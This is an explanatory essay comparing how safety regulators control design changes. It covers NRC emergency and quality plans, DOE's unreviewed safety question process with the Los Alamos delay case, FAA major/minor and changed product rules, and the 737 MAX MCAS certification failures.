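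The weakness is that a promise is only a proxy for safety. Suppose a licensee has promised to inspect every weld of a certain type by eye, and now wants to inspect only the half most likely to crack, using ultrasound. It might well find more cracks, but it would need approval because it would be doing fewer inspections than it promised. It could continue the visual inspections without approval, even if they were less useful.

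In the 1990s the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, argued that the "reduction in commitment" standard often caught changes with little or no effect on safety (NRC, 1998). The institute believed that the NRC treated most changes to quality programmes as reductions, and it wanted criteria much like those in 50.59, which it expected to save its members considerable money. The institute therefore had a financial interest in the change, and its claim about "most" changes is only its impression of how the NRC behaved. Still, the objection follows from the wording of the test, which does not take the size of the effect into account.

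The NRC has kept the standard for quality programmes, and there is a reasonable case for it. A false alarm requires the licensee to send a letter and wait at most 60 days, and the list of exemptions prevents many of the most trivial ones. For an emergency plan, a false alarm would require a licence amendment, which is slower and more expensive, so it makes sense to test capability instead and let a licensee show that a shorter plan works equally well. However, that analysis depends more on judgement and starts to resemble the risk estimates that comparing commitments was supposed to avoid.

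Neither version fully removes the incentive to promise little. Under paragraph (q), the emergency plan includes every change the licensee has made, with or without approval. If a licensee voluntarily adds a third radiation specialist and later finds the post too expensive, removing it may count as a reduction, even though the NRC was satisfied with two. A cautious licensee might therefore leave the third specialist out of the plan. This does limited damage in nuclear power because every plan must meet the NRC's minimum requirements.

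The tests also apply only when somebody changes the document, but an emergency plan can become less effective while its text stays the same, for example if thousands of people move into the area and the roads fill up. The NRC therefore separately requires independent reviews of the emergency programme, on much the same schedule as for the security plans. It also requires licensees to track population growth between censuses and update their evacuation estimates if the growth matters enough. The July 2026 proposal would drop the population tracking, which the NRC considers unnecessary because the evacuation studies after each census already calculate how the estimates would change as the population grows, and because its guidance covers updates when conditions change significantly.

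## US Department of Energy nuclear facilities: the unreviewed safety question

The NRC does not license most of the US government's own nuclear sites, including those that make and dismantle nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owns these sites, hires contractors to run most of them, and regulates their nuclear safety itself. It is also their customer. If the contractor at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which makes plutonium cores for weapons, needs approval for a change, it applies to the same department that is waiting for the cores. An independent federal body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, reviews safety at the weapons sites, but it can only make recommendations.

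The Department of Energy issued its nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, in stages between 1994 and 2001, and revised it in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). The parts on change control apply to facilities in three hazard categories, which depend on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how much harm a release could do.

### The approved analysis and the six questions

The baseline for judging changes is the documented safety analysis, which describes a facility's hazards, the limits within which it can operate safely, and the controls that keep it within them. The department approves this analysis. Under 10 CFR 830.203, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, it must also approve the contractor's procedure for deciding which changes need department approval. The contractor can correct the wording of that procedure on its own but needs approval for any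 other revision, so it can't loosen its change control without the department's knowledge.

Most of the practical detail is in the Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (DOE G 424.1-1C, 2022). The guide is not binding, but contractors must follow their approved procedures, so anything they copy from the guide into a procedure becomes binding on them.

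As at a reactor, engineers first establish that a change is safe, then work out who may approve it. Changes in a category the department has already agreed is harmless, such as work confined to offices, need no screening. Engineers screen the rest by comparing them with the safety analysis, but they can't screen out a change just because the analysis doesn't mention the equipment. For example, a new route for a drinking-water pipe needs a closer look if it passes above the electrical controls for safety equipment, because a leak could disable them.

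The closer look, called an unreviewed safety question determination, consists of six questions that closely resemble the first six reactor criteria. Engineers ask whether the change could increase the probability or consequences of an accident in the safety analysis, or of a malfunction of equipment important to safety. They also ask whether it could create the possibility of a different type of accident or malfunction.

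If the answer to all six questions is no, the contractor may approve the change itself. It keeps the determination on file and sends the department a yearly summary of all its determinations. If any answer is yes, the determination is positive, and the contractor must get the department's approval before making the change. It sends the department any necessary changes to the safety analysis, with their purpose and technical basis.

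A change that relies on a new safety control always raises an unreviewed safety question. Suppose a contractor wants to keep solvents in a room that holds plutonium, and plans to add sprinklers and rely on them in its safety analysis to control a fire. The contractor must ask the department for approval first, even if the room would end up safer than before. Without the sprinklers the solvents would increase the risk, and the department wants to check for itself that the sprinklers are good enough.

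None of the six questions corresponds to the last two reactor criteria, which cover barrier limits and methods of evaluation. Until 2020 the department also treated a reduced "margin of safety" as an unreviewed safety question. When it proposed to drop this criterion, commenters pointed out that the NRC had added new criteria when it made a similar change. The department replied that the criterion was vague and had not led to positive answers on its own, and that the NRC's process for facilities other than reactors did not include the extra criteria. This is a fair reason to drop an ineffective criterion, but none of the six questions directly covers a contractor that switches to a more favourable method of calculation.

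### "Could be increased" and "more than a minimal increase"

Under the department's rule, a change needs approval if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "could be increased". Read literally, this covers any increase, however small. The NRC replaced very similar wording in 1999 with "more than a minimal increase".

In practice the difference is smaller, because the Department of Energy's guide counts only a "discernible increase". Most of the department's safety analyses sort accidents into broad classes, such as "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely", rather than calculating their frequency. A change that moves an accident into a worse class counts as a discernible increase. So does an obvious deterioration within a class, for example if a safety interlock will have to work in harsher conditions than it is qualified for. But a contractor that replaces an interlock with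 a newer model doesn't have to calculate whether the new one is very slightly more likely to fail. The guide calls this approach analogous to the NRC's.

The two tests still differ when an analysis gives a number. In the earlier reactor example, the formula let a licensee raise a calculated dose from 10 rem to 11.5 without approval. A contractor at a department facility must compare the new dose with the 10 rem in its safety analysis, because that figure represents the risk the department has approved. The contractor would probably have to seek approval even for a rise to 10.5.

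The strict wording leaves it to the department to decide whether to give up any safety margin. As a result, its staff have to review some very small increases, and contractors may abandon useful changes to avoid the wait, as the nuclear industry said had happened at reactors. The test also relies heavily on the word "discernible", which has no numerical threshold. An accident could become several times more frequent while staying in the same broad frequency class, and two competent engineers might disagree about whether that increase was discernible.

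The reactor wording avoids many of these applications, but it lets licensees use up part of the margin without seeking approval. Its dose formula would also be little use at many of the department's facilities, because their analyses include no calculated dose for most accidents.

### When the approved analysis may be wrong

A reactor licensee applies the 10 CFR 50.59 test when somebody proposes a change, test or experiment. Other NRC requirements cover errors found in an existing analysis. The department's rule covers both in the same process. A contractor must also act when it learns of a "potential inadequacy" in the safety analysis, even if nobody has proposed a change. For example, it may find that a building has two pumps instead of the three described in the analysis, or that a calculation contains a mistake.

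The contractor then has four duties:

1. It must put the facility in a safe condition and keep it there, usually by restricting work.
2. It must notify the department.
3. It must carry out an unreviewed safety question determination and promptly report the result.
4. It must send the department an evaluation of the safety of the situation before it lifts any of the restrictions.

In the third step, engineers apply the six questions to what they have found, as if someone had just proposed it. If a change from three pumps to two would have passed, the contractor could have approved it alone, so the contractor doesn't need the department to approve the evaluation. If the change would not have passed, the department should approve the evaluation before the restrictions end.

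The Department of Energy's guide recommends that a contractor take at most seven days to investigate whether the analysis may be inadequate, and at most seven more to make the determination. If the result is positive, the evaluation should follow within 30 days, unless the facility is already in a shutdown state where the problem poses no hazard. A contractor that needs to keep operating for longer can ask the department to approve a "justification for continued operation", which sets temporary controls and a definite end point no more than 12 months away. The contractor can't use one for planned work, or to revive a change the department has already refused.

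The contractor doesn't have to prove the analysis is wrong before it acts, but it may first check that the information is credible. New safety requirements and better analytical methods do not trigger the duty by themselves. Otherwise, every advance in analysis could stop work across the country. However, this exemption also allows old baselines to remain in use for a long time. In 2014 the department published a clearer standard for writing safety analyses. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Implementation of Department of Energy Standard 3009-2014* (2025) found that sites still had not widely adopted it, although doing so could bring important safety improvements.

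### Sixty-five days at Los Alamos

A case from the Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos shows how the duty works and where it can go wrong. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Complex-Wide Implementation of the Potential Inadequacy of the Safety Analysis Process* (2020), members of the Board's staff raised concerns on 11 June 2018 about the dose conversion factors in the facility's safety analysis for heat-source plutonium, a form that gives off enough heat to power spacecraft. Analysts use these factors to calculate the radiation dose from the amount of radioactive material a person takes in. If the factors are too low, the analysis understates the dose from every accident involving heat-source plutonium.

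Nobody had altered the building or proposed to, so a test limited to proposed changes would not have applied. Under the department's rule, the laboratory had to find out quickly whether its analysis might be inadequate and, if so, make the facility safe. But its safety staff first held several meetings with colleagues and did not start the formal investigation until 18 July, 37 days after the warning. On 15 August the laboratory declared a potential inadequacy and imposed restrictions. The formal investigation had taken 28 days, and the Board's staff measured Los Alamos cases from this period against a 15-day limit.

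The facility therefore went 65 days without restrictions that the laboratory eventually considered necessary. The error might have been small, so this doesn't show that workers or the public were in serious danger. But the rule requires restrictions before the full evaluation because nobody yet knows how large the error is.

### Late determinations and the department's replies

Los Alamos was not the only site with long delays. At the time, the department's guide allowed "hours to days but not weeks" for the first investigation, and each site interpreted this in its own way. The Board's staff collected figures from several sites for 2016 to 2020:

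| Site | Time allowed before declaring a potential inadequacy | Cases | Average time | Longest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 15 days | 80 | 13.9 days | 44 days |
| Pantex, Texas | 10 business days | 54 | 7.4 days | 60 days |
| Y-12, Tennessee | 10 business days | 50 | 9.0 days | 109 days |

The time limits did not match how hazardous each site was. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico, had the shortest limit, at three business days. Yet its safety analysis contained no accident that would expose the public to a dose above the department's guideline, even without safety controls. At Pantex and Los Alamos, possible accidents could greatly exceed that guideline. The waste plant told the Board's staff that it had chosen its limit to avoid disrupting shipments.

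The averages also leave out some of the delay. Savannah River, a site in South Carolina, averaged only 2.6 days, but it counted from when an employee signed a form. It recorded one case as taking zero days, although someone had discovered the problem about nine days earlier. Pantex sometimes knew of a concern but kept working until the laboratory responsible for the weapon's design sent a formal notice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff considered such informal waiting periods contrary to the rule.

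Another concern was who heard of a problem. In 2017 the department stopped requiring contractors to enter potential inadequacies into its national reporting system. After that, most sites told the department's local representative, but headquarters had no formal way of finding out.

The 2022 guide addresses both complaints on paper. It includes the seven-day limits and recommends written notice to the manager of the local office and to one of the department's chiefs of nuclear safety. But a contractor's procedure may let the department extend the limits case by case, and the guide is not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2020-1, 10 CFR 830, Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2020) had argued that the department's binding requirements for unreviewed safety questions were too few to produce consistent results, and that the department's proposed revision of the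 rule would "erode the regulatory framework".

One disputed part of that revision was the Department of Energy's proposal to drop its annual approval of contractors' safety analyses. The older text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required contractors to submit an updated analysis for approval every year unless nothing had changed. Commenters objected that without this approval, everything would depend on how well contractors carried out their determinations. The department agreed that determinations would matter more and said it intended this. It preferred to approve significant changes when contractors proposed them, rather than again in a yearly review, and said it could still order changes at any time. This removes some duplicated work, but the annual approval had also given the department a regular chance to notice changes that a contractor had wrongly approved itself.

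### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The department has recently loosened many of its requirements but has been more cautious with Part 830. Its *Zero-Based Regulating*, published in May 2026, proposed expiry dates for many regulations but not for Part 830. The department explained that the rule underpins a federal scheme covering its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents. Firms might be unwilling to work for the department if the rule could expire.

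The Department of Energy's rules for reactor projects have changed more. National Public Radio reported that in 2025 the department secretly rewrote its safety and security directives for experimental reactors. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, responded that the rewrite cut hundreds of pages of detailed requirements and left much more to the companies' discretion. In January 2026 the department proposed separate changes to its worker safety rules in *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026).

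In August 2026 the Department of Energy revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and production plants, and cancelled four. It described the old requirements as outdated and duplicative, and promised to preserve strong oversight (*Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). In a letter of 20 November published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate the changes, including whether contractors had drafted any of the new wording. They were also concerned that the changes eliminated standardised incident reporting.

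Neither the announcement nor the letter mentions the guide on unreviewed safety questions. Incident reporting is still relevant because the 2022 guide lets contractors use the national reporting system to notify the department of a potential inadequacy. If a contractor lost this route, it would need another, because 10 CFR 830.203 would still require it to give notice. The department cannot amend a regulation by revising a directive.

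Outside scrutiny appears to have weakened at the same time. Nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an appeal on a website that campaigns against nuclear power and weapons, reported in August that the Board had only one of its five members left and could not issue formal recommendations. It also accused the department of denying the Board's inspectors access to sites including Los Alamos. The annual summaries that the rule requires go only to the department. The public figures on late determinations exist because the Board's staff requested the sites' procedures and records.

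## Aircraft design: major and minor changes and the changed product rule

Safety rules for airliners get stricter over time, but a successful design can stay in production for decades. When a manufacturer changes an old design, the regulator must decide who may approve the change, as with a reactor. It must also decide which year's rules the changed aircraft has to meet.

### The type certificate and its certification basis

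The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the design meets a set of airworthiness rules called the certification basis, normally the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applied. If the FAA later tightens one of these rules, the manufacturer can usually keep building the same design under the old version.

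The FAA can override this arrangement by writing rules that cover aircraft already in production or in service. When it finds an unsafe condition, it can also issue an airworthiness directive, which makes correction compulsory. Otherwise, the certification basis stays the same until someone changes the design.

### Minor and major changes

Under 14 CFR 21.93 (*Changes to Type Certificates*), a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A new cabin latch that weighs the same as the old one and holds as firmly would be minor. Good effects count as well as bad ones, so a much stronger wing spar would be major.

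The rule does not define "appreciable". MARPA's *21.93 New Proposed Standards for Distinguishing Major/Minor Changes in Type Design* (2009), from a trade association for makers of replacement parts, describes considerable debate over where the line between major and minor changes falls. The FAA had drafted guidance to settle the matter, but the association objected that the draft seemed to add uncertainty, according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). The FAA holds that a manufacturer changing its own design must classify the change, whereas the association pointed out that 21.93 puts no such duty on anyone. In practice, somebody has to classify each change because major and minor changes follow different approval routes.

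A firm may approve a minor change itself, "under a method acceptable to the FAA", before it sends the agency any data. For a major change, the applicant must supply supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and sign a statement to that effect. The FAA usually approves a large change by amending the type certificate, or by issuing a supplemental type certificate if a firm other than the certificate holder designed the change. As with screening at a reactor, a change that a firm wrongly classifies as minor skips this review.

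### Delegated approval

Even for major changes, the person who checks the data often works for the manufacturer. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work, and a large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization, which allows a unit of its employees to examine test reports and calculations and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. Some authorised firms can issue supplemental type certificates themselves. The FAA approves the unit's procedures, audits its work and can keep any decision for itself.

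Delegated approval differs legally from a self-approved change because an engineer in an authorised unit exercises the FAA's authority, not the company's. Delegation has strong practical justification, since an airliner requires thousands of separate findings and the people who know the design best mostly work at the company. But those engineers' pay and promotion depend on an employer that wants the aircraft certified on time. Delegation works only if they can refuse a finding without harming their careers, and if the FAA knows enough about the design to recognise which findings it should make itself.

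### Current rules or old ones

The second test, 14 CFR 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines whether an altered design may keep its old certification basis. An earlier version, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, generally let the applicant choose between the rules in its type certificate and the current ones. The FAA (2000) made the current rules the default because manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and making more changes to existing ones. Since then, the change and the areas it affects have had to meet the rules in force on the date of the application, unless an exception applies.

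The main guidance is an advisory circular, the FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016). It is not binding, but an applicant that chooses to follow it must follow all of it. Together with 21.93 and a separate rule on new type certificates, 21.101 produces four classes of change:

| Class | Rules that apply | Example for an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The existing certification basis | A new cabin latch of equal weight and strength |
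| Major but not significant | The existing certification basis, if adequate | Carbon brakes in place of steel ones |
| Significant | Current rules for the change and the areas it affects, with exceptions | A longer fuselage |
| Substantial | Current rules for the whole aircraft, under a new type certificate | Two engines in place of four |

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. Adding a large cargo door changes the configuration, and building the primary structure from composites instead of metal changes the principles of construction. The third condition is the broadest. Switching from hydraulic to electric brakes meets it because the assumptions about the aeroplane's performance no longer hold, but fitting carbon brakes does not. For airliners,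 the FAA also counts an increase of more than 10% in design weight, take-off thrust or cabin pressure as significant.

The manufacturer has to count earlier changes of the same kind. In one of the circular's examples, an applicant wants to raise an aircraft's weight by 5% after two earlier increases of 4% and 3%, neither of which added newer rules to the aircraft's certification basis. The FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12%, which exceeds the threshold. The count restarts once the manufacturer updates the certification basis for the affected area.

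The applicant proposes whether to class a change as significant, but the FAA makes the final decision, which is a much stronger check than a reactor licensee faces. However, the FAA decides only on changes that somebody has already classed as major, because minor changes automatically count as not significant.

### A longer fuselage and a new cabin

Suppose a manufacturer wants to lengthen the fuselage of an existing airliner to fit more passengers. It first identifies the exact configuration it is changing, because one model name can cover very different aircraft. It then checks whether the change is substantial, meaning that most of the evidence behind the original approval would no longer apply.

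Next, it groups the changes that depend on one another. The longer fuselage makes the aircraft heavier, and the extra weight may require more thrust, so all three belong together. The FAA judges new flight deck electronics separately, even if the manufacturer introduces them at the same time, because they serve another purpose. The reactor guidelines have a similar rule for linked changes.

The longer fuselage changes the general configuration and invalidates some certification assumptions, so the group of changes is significant. The new section and everything it affects must meet current rules. This includes the cabin interior, even if the manufacturer keeps the old seats and panels, because a longer cabin changes how passengers get out in an emergency and the forces on them in a crash landing.

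Suppose an airline wants only a new interior, with new seats, galleys, lavatories and wall panels, in a fuselage of the same length. The general configuration and principles of construction stay the same and the certification assumptions remain valid, so the change is not significant and the old rules can still apply.

In another of the circular's examples, an older airliner's certification basis does not include the rule requiring seats that pass dynamic crash tests. One owner installs an interior that meets the rule because the rule applies to its type of operation. It later sells the aircraft to an operator that doesn't have to meet the rule, and the new owner may install another interior without crash-tested seats. The FAA compares the second interior with the original aircraft, so the aircraft can lose a safety improvement it already had.

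### The exceptions

After a significant change, the manufacturer can still apply the old rules to some parts of the aircraft. The simplest exception covers areas that the change doesn't affect, though the manufacturer has to justify where it draws the boundary.

An applicant may also keep an older rule where the latest one would not "contribute materially to the level of safety". It might support its case with a good service record, or with a design feature that exceeds the older rule without fully meeting the latest one. In the FAA's example, an applicant adds winglets, which require a few new fasteners in the wing fuel tanks. The latest rule requires structural protection against lightning. The fasteners have sealed caps that exceed the older rule but fall short of the latest one. The applicant may keep the older rule if it shows that full compliance would add little to safety, but it must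 then keep the sealed caps as part of the approved design.

The last exception is for rules that would improve safety but be impractical to meet. The applicant must show that the cost of complying is out of proportion to the safety gain. It can't argue that it is a small company or short of money, and the cost of revising drawings and paperwork doesn't count. The FAA admits that clear criteria for this judgement are hard to specify.

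None of these exceptions lets a manufacturer use rules older than its existing certification basis. If the old rules do not adequately cover a new feature, the FAA can impose later rules or write special conditions, even if the change is not significant.

### Affordable improvements and old designs

The argument for letting manufacturers change old designs under the old rules is that many changes make aircraft safer, and manufacturers would make fewer of them if each one required redesigning the surrounding structure. The FAA reasons that it makes little sense to force changes on well-understood designs with acceptable service records just to meet a new standard. Millions of flights can be better evidence that a fuel pump is safe than compliance with a rule written after it was designed. The circular makes an exception for new rules that the FAA wrote to correct a fault in the design being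 changed.

The opposing argument is that a manufacturer can keep avoiding a modern requirement as long as it never makes a large enough change in the relevant area. The circular describes a hypothetical family of aircraft, the X-100, X-200 and X-300, in which all three models follow the version of the structural damage tolerance rule that applied to the first, because the FAA granted an exception for the second and the third inherited it. When the manufacturer proposes another change, it has to examine whether the accumulated differences now call for a later version, but the answer may still be no. The FAA made the 2000 rule because small changes had been accumulating into significant differences, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

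An aircraft's service record is a good reason to keep old rules for parts that work as they always did, but a much weaker one when new software or engines change how those parts interact, because past flights did not test the new combination. The Boeing 737 received its first type certificate in 1967. Half a century later, regulators approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to that certificate, and two of the aircraft crashed soon after the model entered service.

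### Reforms since 2020

After those crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which tightened oversight of delegation, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*. The FAA must now approve the individual members of an airliner manufacturer's authorised unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The FAA must also generally check assumptions about pilot behaviour before it delegates any finding on a critical design feature. Industry executives have since argued that the stricter rules could slow innovation.

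The Act also required an international review of the changed product rule. Aviation authorities from the United States, Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan took part, according to CAEP's *US Changed Product Rule* (2024), a paper for a United Nations aviation committee. They published their proposals in December 2022 in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations*. The most important proposal was a "reference type design", a fixed configuration for judging when an aircraft has changed so much that it needs a new type certificate. This would prevent a manufacturer from repeatedly extending a design by comparing each model only with the one before.

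The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), an industry committee advising the FAA, was unenthusiastic about the idea. It asked for relief for products already approved or in development, and for the right to add further reference designs to the same certificate. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), published in July, accepted a compromise. A manufacturer could establish a new reference design only by showing that the whole aircraft met a single later set of rules, without the usual exceptions. This is a reasonable condition for resetting the comparison, because it would force the manufacturer to deal with the old requirements it had carried forward. Relief for existing products would weaken the reform where it matters most, since these include the oldest designs.

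The addendum also proposes a stricter way to work out which areas a change affects. If a manufacturer fits a new wing, the structure that joins it to the fuselage is affected, but the fuselage further back may not be. The manufacturer could measure the strain there in flight to show that the loads had not changed. If it didn't investigate, or the results were inconclusive, the area would count as affected. The committee had first wanted to consider practicality when deciding which areas were affected. The foreign and US authorities rejected this, so a manufacturer would have to identify everything affected before asking for exceptions.

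A second law, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, required the FAA to propose a rule under which it must give public notice and take comments before granting an exception for impracticality. The committee would put this commitment in the rule's preamble, not in the regulation, and would let the FAA skip the notice if it thought comments were unlikely to add anything. Exceptions for rules that add little to safety would not need notice and comment. Applicants would therefore have a reason to argue that a rule adds little to safety, even when their real objection was its cost. The international group had suggested merging the two exceptions, which would remove this incentive, but the industry wants to keep them separate.

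All 23 voting members of the committee came from manufacturers, suppliers and trade associations. Twenty-two returned ballots on the addendum and none opposed it. Regulators took part but could not vote, and no voting member represented airline passengers or pilots' unions.

The FAA had aimed to update the changed product rule by the end of 2025, according to Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, but in mid-August 2026 the text of 21.101 still contained none of these reforms. That June, the FAA proposed modernising the airworthiness standards for airliners and their engines. It expects this to reduce the number of exemptions and special conditions and to speed up certification of new and changed designs, but the new standards would still apply to an old design only if 21.101 required it.

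## The Boeing 737 MAX: how a consequential change was classified too low

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the 737's original type certificate. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, a software function called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing had greatly extended MCAS during flight testing but had decided that the existing safety analysis still covered it.

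The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the most detailed technical account of the certification. The FAA set up the review after the second crash, with specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. They worked for about five months, including two weeks with Boeing's certification documents. They had only preliminary reports on the crashes.

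### How MCAS grew

The MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG. Without further changes, it risked failing the FAA's handling requirements in tight turns at high speed, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, to push the nose down. In the version the FAA certified, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate it.

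During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to those conditions. Slow air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The original MCAS could move it by about 0.6 degrees at a time, and the extended version by about 2.5 degrees.

Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, because the MAX's version differed from the tanker's in important ways. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls. MCAS used the stabiliser to change how heavy the controls felt, a use that regulators had not anticipated when they wrote the rules.

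### An analysis of the earlier version

Boeing analysed failures for Revision C of the software's requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after C.

Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added the low-speed case, because it considered that case less demanding than the high-speed one. In the terms used for reactors, it screened the change out. The reasoning has some merit, since a given movement of the stabiliser has more effect at high speed. But the new version could move the stabiliser about four times as far, and it could act soon after take-off, when the aircraft is near the ground and the crew is busy. A new evaluation could have established whether the low-speed case was in fact less demanding.

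Boeing also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each one. But if they undid only half of each 2.5-degree movement, three activations would leave it 3.75 degrees out of position.

The analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. Boeing had already given the worst rating, catastrophic, to the case in which one angle-of-attack sensor is lost and the other gives false readings, so it did not update this analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a false reading from a single sensor much more dangerous, and one sensor is far more likely to fail than two.

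The changed product rule covers only a change and the areas it affects, so it did little to direct attention to the MAX's angle-of-attack sensors. They were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS relied on the sensors but did not affect them. Members of the review recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change".

Classifying the whole aircraft more carefully would not have helped much either under the guidance of the time. The guidance on when a change is substantial enough to need a new type certificate focused on large structural changes, and did not treat new software or a new role for the crew as substantial. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX could be certified as a derivative of the 737, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that they and Boeing had followed the rules on this point.

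### Four seconds

Engineers classify possible failures from minor to catastrophic, and more severe failures must be less likely and better protected against. Under the FAA's fail-safe principles, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Rating false MCAS activation as catastrophic would therefore have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger it. The lower rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond.

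Boeing assumed that they would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moves the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so before they intervened it would have moved by:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing did not expect the pilots to have trouble overcoming that. But a full low-speed activation lasts about nine seconds, so a crew that took ten seconds to respond would face the full 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement.

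The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows a pilot one second to notice a malfunction and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these figures. The three-second allowance dates back to the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and how to respond to it. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even for events they expected. In some FAA studies, non-airline pilots took many minutes to respond.

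A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off other warnings, which can distract a crew from the moving stabiliser. Boeing did not fully assess the resulting workload, and nobody designed human factors tests for MCAS. A late response could make recovery harder still. Pilots who switched off the electric trim before correcting the stabiliser had to turn a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabiliser is out of position. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force.

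The probability calculation had its own weak assumption. A failure rated "hazardous", one class below catastrophic, should have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. Boeing's assessment included a factor of 10⁻³ for the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. This left a much easier target for the system itself:

10⁻⁴ (system failure) × 10⁻³ (flight conditions) = 10⁻⁷

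The review's members considered this non-standard. They thought the FAA had meant the 10⁻³ figure to help choose flight tests, not to show that a system was reliable enough. The figure also depends on the conditions in which MCAS can act, so extending MCAS to low speeds was a reason to recheck it.

According to the preliminary accident reports, neither crew responded as Boeing had assumed, and both aircraft ended up severely out of trim. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. This still relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after that.

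### What the FAA's reviewers knew

The FAA delegated much of the checking to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, only 24 of them engineers, who covered five families of Boeing aircraft. The FAA initially kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing's unit.

Even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to learn from the certification documents how MCAS had changed. Boeing had adapted many of them from 737 NG documents, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing did not update its certification plans to cover the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The assumptions about pilots remained in Boeing's internal records.

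Some FAA staff may have attended briefings on MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish what they had learned there. Its members believed that specialists who knew the details would probably have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. They thought the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because it concerns a basic property of the design, not an obscure software fault.

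Engineers in Boeing's unit faced obstacles to raising concerns. They had to try to settle problems inside the unit first, and they had to give the unit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA. The FAA's oversight office had interviewed the engineers and made a formal finding about undue pressure.

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the structure of the Boeing unit doing certification work for the FAA did not ensure that its members were independent enough. Delegation had therefore weakened two safeguards, the reviewers' independence and the FAA's knowledge of the system, because the people who had the information worked for Boeing.

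### The manual and the simulator

Another FAA group decided how much training pilots would need to move from the 737 NG to the MAX. One of Boeing's design objectives was "Level B" training, which pilots can complete on a computer without a flight simulator, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. Simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots off the schedule, and Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required them. Boeing therefore had a strong commercial reason to present the MAX as similar to the NG.

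FAA staff were concerned that the many differences between the two models might together require more than Level B training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting the differences together and that the FAA's guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016.

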